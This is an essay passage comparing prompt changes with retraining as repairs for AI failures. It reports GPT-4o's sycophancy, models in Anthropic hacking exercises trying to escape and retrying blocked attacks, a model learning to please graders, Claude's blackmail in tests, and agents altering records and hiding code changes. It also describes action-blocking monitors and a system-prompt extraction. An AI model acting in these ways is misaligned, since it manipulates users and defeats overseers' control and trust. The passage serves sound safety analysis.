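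Some language model failures are the opposite kind, where the prompt sets off the failure but the weights are the better place to repair it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o partly on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers mainly when the prompt asked for a Python string. A developer can't expect users to avoid asking for Python strings, and wouldn't know which other requests to forbid. Retraining the model without the insecure code would probably prevent the misaligned answers to all such requests.

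Instead of asking which cause was larger, a company can ask which change would prevent the most harm over the prompts that people will really send, at what cost and with what side effects. The harm that a repair prevents is a sum over the kinds of prompt p:

harm prevented = Σ frequency(p) × [failure rate before(p) − failure rate after(p)] × harm per failure(p)

If the repair makes the model worse on some prompts, their terms are negative.

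### What each repair would save

The refund company's failure rates show how far this sum can differ from a division of blame. Model B fails in 3 per cent of runs under the plain prompt and 60 per cent under the pressing one, while model A fails in 1 and 2 per cent. Suppose the company runs several online shops and uses model B for all of its million conversations a year. One small shop, with 1 per cent of the conversations, uses the pressing prompt, and the others use the plain one. The company then has 990,000 × 0.03 = 29,700 failures under the plain prompt and 10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000 under the pressing one, or 35,700 in total. The table compares this with a company that uses the pressing prompt in half of its conversations.

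| Failures per million conversations | 1% pressing | 50% pressing |
|---|---|---|
| **No repair** | 35,700 | 315,000 |
| **Drop the pressing prompt** | 30,000 (saves 5,700) | 30,000 (saves 285,000) |
| **Switch to model A** | 10,100 (saves 25,600) | 15,000 (saves 300,000) |
| **Do both** | 10,000 (saves 25,700) | 10,000 (saves 305,000) |

In both columns, the prompt and the weights made almost the same difference to a promise made under the pressing prompt. But in the first column, switching models prevents four and a half times as many failures as dropping the pressing prompt, because most of that company's customers never encounter that prompt, and without it model B fails three times as often as model A.

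With these rates, switching to model A prevents more failures than rewriting the prompt, whatever the mix of the two prompts. But rewriting a sentence costs almost nothing, so switching isn't automatically the better choice. It makes sense to calculate what switching costs per failure prevented as if the prompt had already been fixed. Suppose model A costs one cent more per conversation, or $10,000 a year. In the second column, switching prevents 300,000 failures, at about 3 cents each. If the company drops the pressing prompt first, only 30,000 failures remain, and switching prevents 20,000 of them, at 50 cents each.

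The company would also have to check what else the switch changes. If model A wrongly refused a genuine refund in 2 more of every 100 conversations, the switch would add 20,000 failures a year, as many as it prevents once the pressing prompt is gone.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI used both kinds of repair within two days in April 2025. On Friday 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

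Willison published a comparison of the system prompts from before and after the change. The prompts came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker who said he had tricked the model into revealing its prompt (Fortune, 2025). The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The problem looked like a bad line in the prompt, much like the line about reflecting a post's tone that xAI later blamed for Grok's posts. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

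But OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause, and others reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The update had also included new weights, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out. So the new prompt was more like the diet for phenylketonuria, a change in one place that relieved a fault in another. When a new line in a prompt reduces a failure, we can't conclude that an old line caused the failure.

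OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account described several changes to training, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That would be an interaction between causes within the training. Testing it would have required retraining the model without each change in turn, and OpenAI reported no such test.

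*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points to a different stage of training. It reports that in the several model families measured, supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies, usually added more sycophancy than any other stage. Both accounts could be right, because OpenAI was explaining why one version was worse than the one before it, not why models flatter people at all. Removing the thumbs-up reward might undo the change in April but still leave a lot of flattery.

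OpenAI had released the update after its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI's written rules for its models had a section against sycophancy.

For GPT-5, which came out that August, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. The trials with real users are better evidence, because the training may have rewarded much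 the same thing that the fixed test measures. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the sycophancy reward may not account for all of the improvement.

In the same document, OpenAI wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than changes in post-training. It gave no figure for the effect of that Sunday night's prompt change. The case also shows that a developer can change the weights quickly by restoring an older version, if it has kept one, but this loses whatever the update had improved.

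### A habit that outlasted its prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a sillier fault that is easier to trace. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent with it as without it.

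Fixing the larger cause would have meant removing that prompt. OpenAI did so in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found that the reward it had used to train the personality tended to favour replies with creature words. It gave that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as the habit grew with the prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the models' replies that mentioned goblins then ended up in later training data.

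OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to keep the creatures out. It also published a command that lets users who like the goblins run Codex without that instruction. A prompt repair is weak in this respect, because it lasts only as long as the person who controls the prompt wants it to. OpenAI's account leaves it unclear whether the repair to the training worked, because it includes no results from a model trained afterwards.

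### Repairs after the hacking incidents

The surest repair after Anthropic's hacking incidents was to isolate practice exercises from the internet, which changes neither the wording of the prompt nor the weights. Without a connection, even a reckless model can't use an exercise to attack anyone outside. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow when they use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should isolate exercises from the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

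Anthropic also changed its advice on prompts. It now recommends that every prompt state what is in scope, using instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can turn out to be false, as it did in the incidents, and the model then has to guess what that implies. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic published no comparison of the two wordings. In the reruns of Mythos 5, the effect of a reminder about scope soon wore off.

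For that reason it helps to have a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model remembering anything. Anthropic built a classifier that checks each action before it takes effect. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later tried several safeguards on the transcripts of three incidents and reported that the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, without giving rates. It did give rates for auto mode, a safeguard in its programming product that refuses a dangerous action but lets the model continue:

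| | Actions that auto mode would have refused | What the model did after a refusal, in a few reruns |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 66% | Often tried something similar and met another refusal |
| **Opus 4.7** | 55% | Generally gave up the attack |
| **Internal research model** | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

How much the same safeguard helped therefore depended on the weights. Anthropic suspects that auto mode missed most of the research model's actions because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Another filter, which stops people from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three transcripts within the first 7,000 tokens. But it would have blocked them mainly because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so nobody could run the tests with it on.

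Anthropic began repairing its training before the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, one of several signs that it was learning to please whoever graded it. In April the company froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Since the incidents it has renewed this work and continued to add alignment environments, the tasks that reward a model for accepting failure.

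The retraining experiment with Mythos 5 is still the best evidence for these tasks. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had a median score of 1 out of 10 for biased reasoning, against 4 for Mythos 5, and did much less harm in the replica. They are weaker evidence because Anthropic can't say for certain which of its changes helped. It had made those changes for other reasons, and it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents.

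Anthropic left its early alignment environments out of Mythos 5 partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Staff also found the version without them much more usable, though the versions differed in other ways too. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake and doubts that the environments caused much laziness. None of its alignment tests at the time included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real, so the tests couldn't show how much the environments would have helped in that kind of exercise.

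### What a prompt can and can't repair

OpenAI's view that system prompts have a limited effect may be out of date, at least for flattery. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had eight models talk with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement over five rounds. They tried an ordinary system prompt and one that told the model to put accuracy first, and on four of the models they also tried one that asked for both accuracy and warmth. Another model judged how often each of the eight gave in or flattered the user, and how often it was cold, meaning it ignored or distorted what users had shared about themselves.

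| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic** | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold** | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 2% |
| **GPT-6-Astra, sycophantic** | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| **GPT-6-Astra, cold** | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 1% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, so changing a prompt can be an effective repair. It can also have side effects, such as the coldness, which a company measuring only sycophancy would have missed. The third prompt avoided most of that coldness, but Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted it by hand to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. These instructions held up over five rounds of conversation, whereas Mythos 5's worst run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

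The ordinary-prompt column also suggests that retraining has not solved the problem. More than a year after OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less, its newer GPT-6-Astra still failed in over a quarter of these conversations. The conversations are harder than everyday use, so the figure doesn't contradict the improvement OpenAI measured.

Bućan and colleagues distinguish a model's defaults from its limits, which helps in choosing between the two kinds of repair. Whoever writes the system prompt can change a default, for instance by telling a left-leaning model to answer from the right. But a model may also have limits, such as a position it doesn't reach even under stronger instructions or a refusal rate that no wording lowers. The researchers argue that correcting these limits takes fine-tuning, retraining or direct changes to the activations. In small trials, they asked models to combine left-wing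 economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, but the models still tended towards the more familiar pairings of left with progressive and right with traditional.

This is plausible, but some other prompt might still get the model to a position that a handful of personas failed to reach. Bućan and colleagues leave open whether only retraining could remove such a limit. A developer may also make a repair specifically to impose a limit. If xAI wants no deployer or user to be able to make Grok praise Hitler, a line in its own system prompt won't be enough, because the line protects only the products that include it.

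Changing the weights affects every product built on the model, but people can still overestimate what it has fixed. Removing one instruction made Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail in tests much rarer but didn't end it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said that newer models no longer do it. Yet a follow-up post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes other failures, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Good results on the original blackmail tests evidently don't rule these out.

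Retraining can also create new faults. A developer worried about the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues measured might train its model to be warmer. But *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that such training can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. After changing the weights, the developer has to test both the prompts on which the old model failed and those on which it did well.
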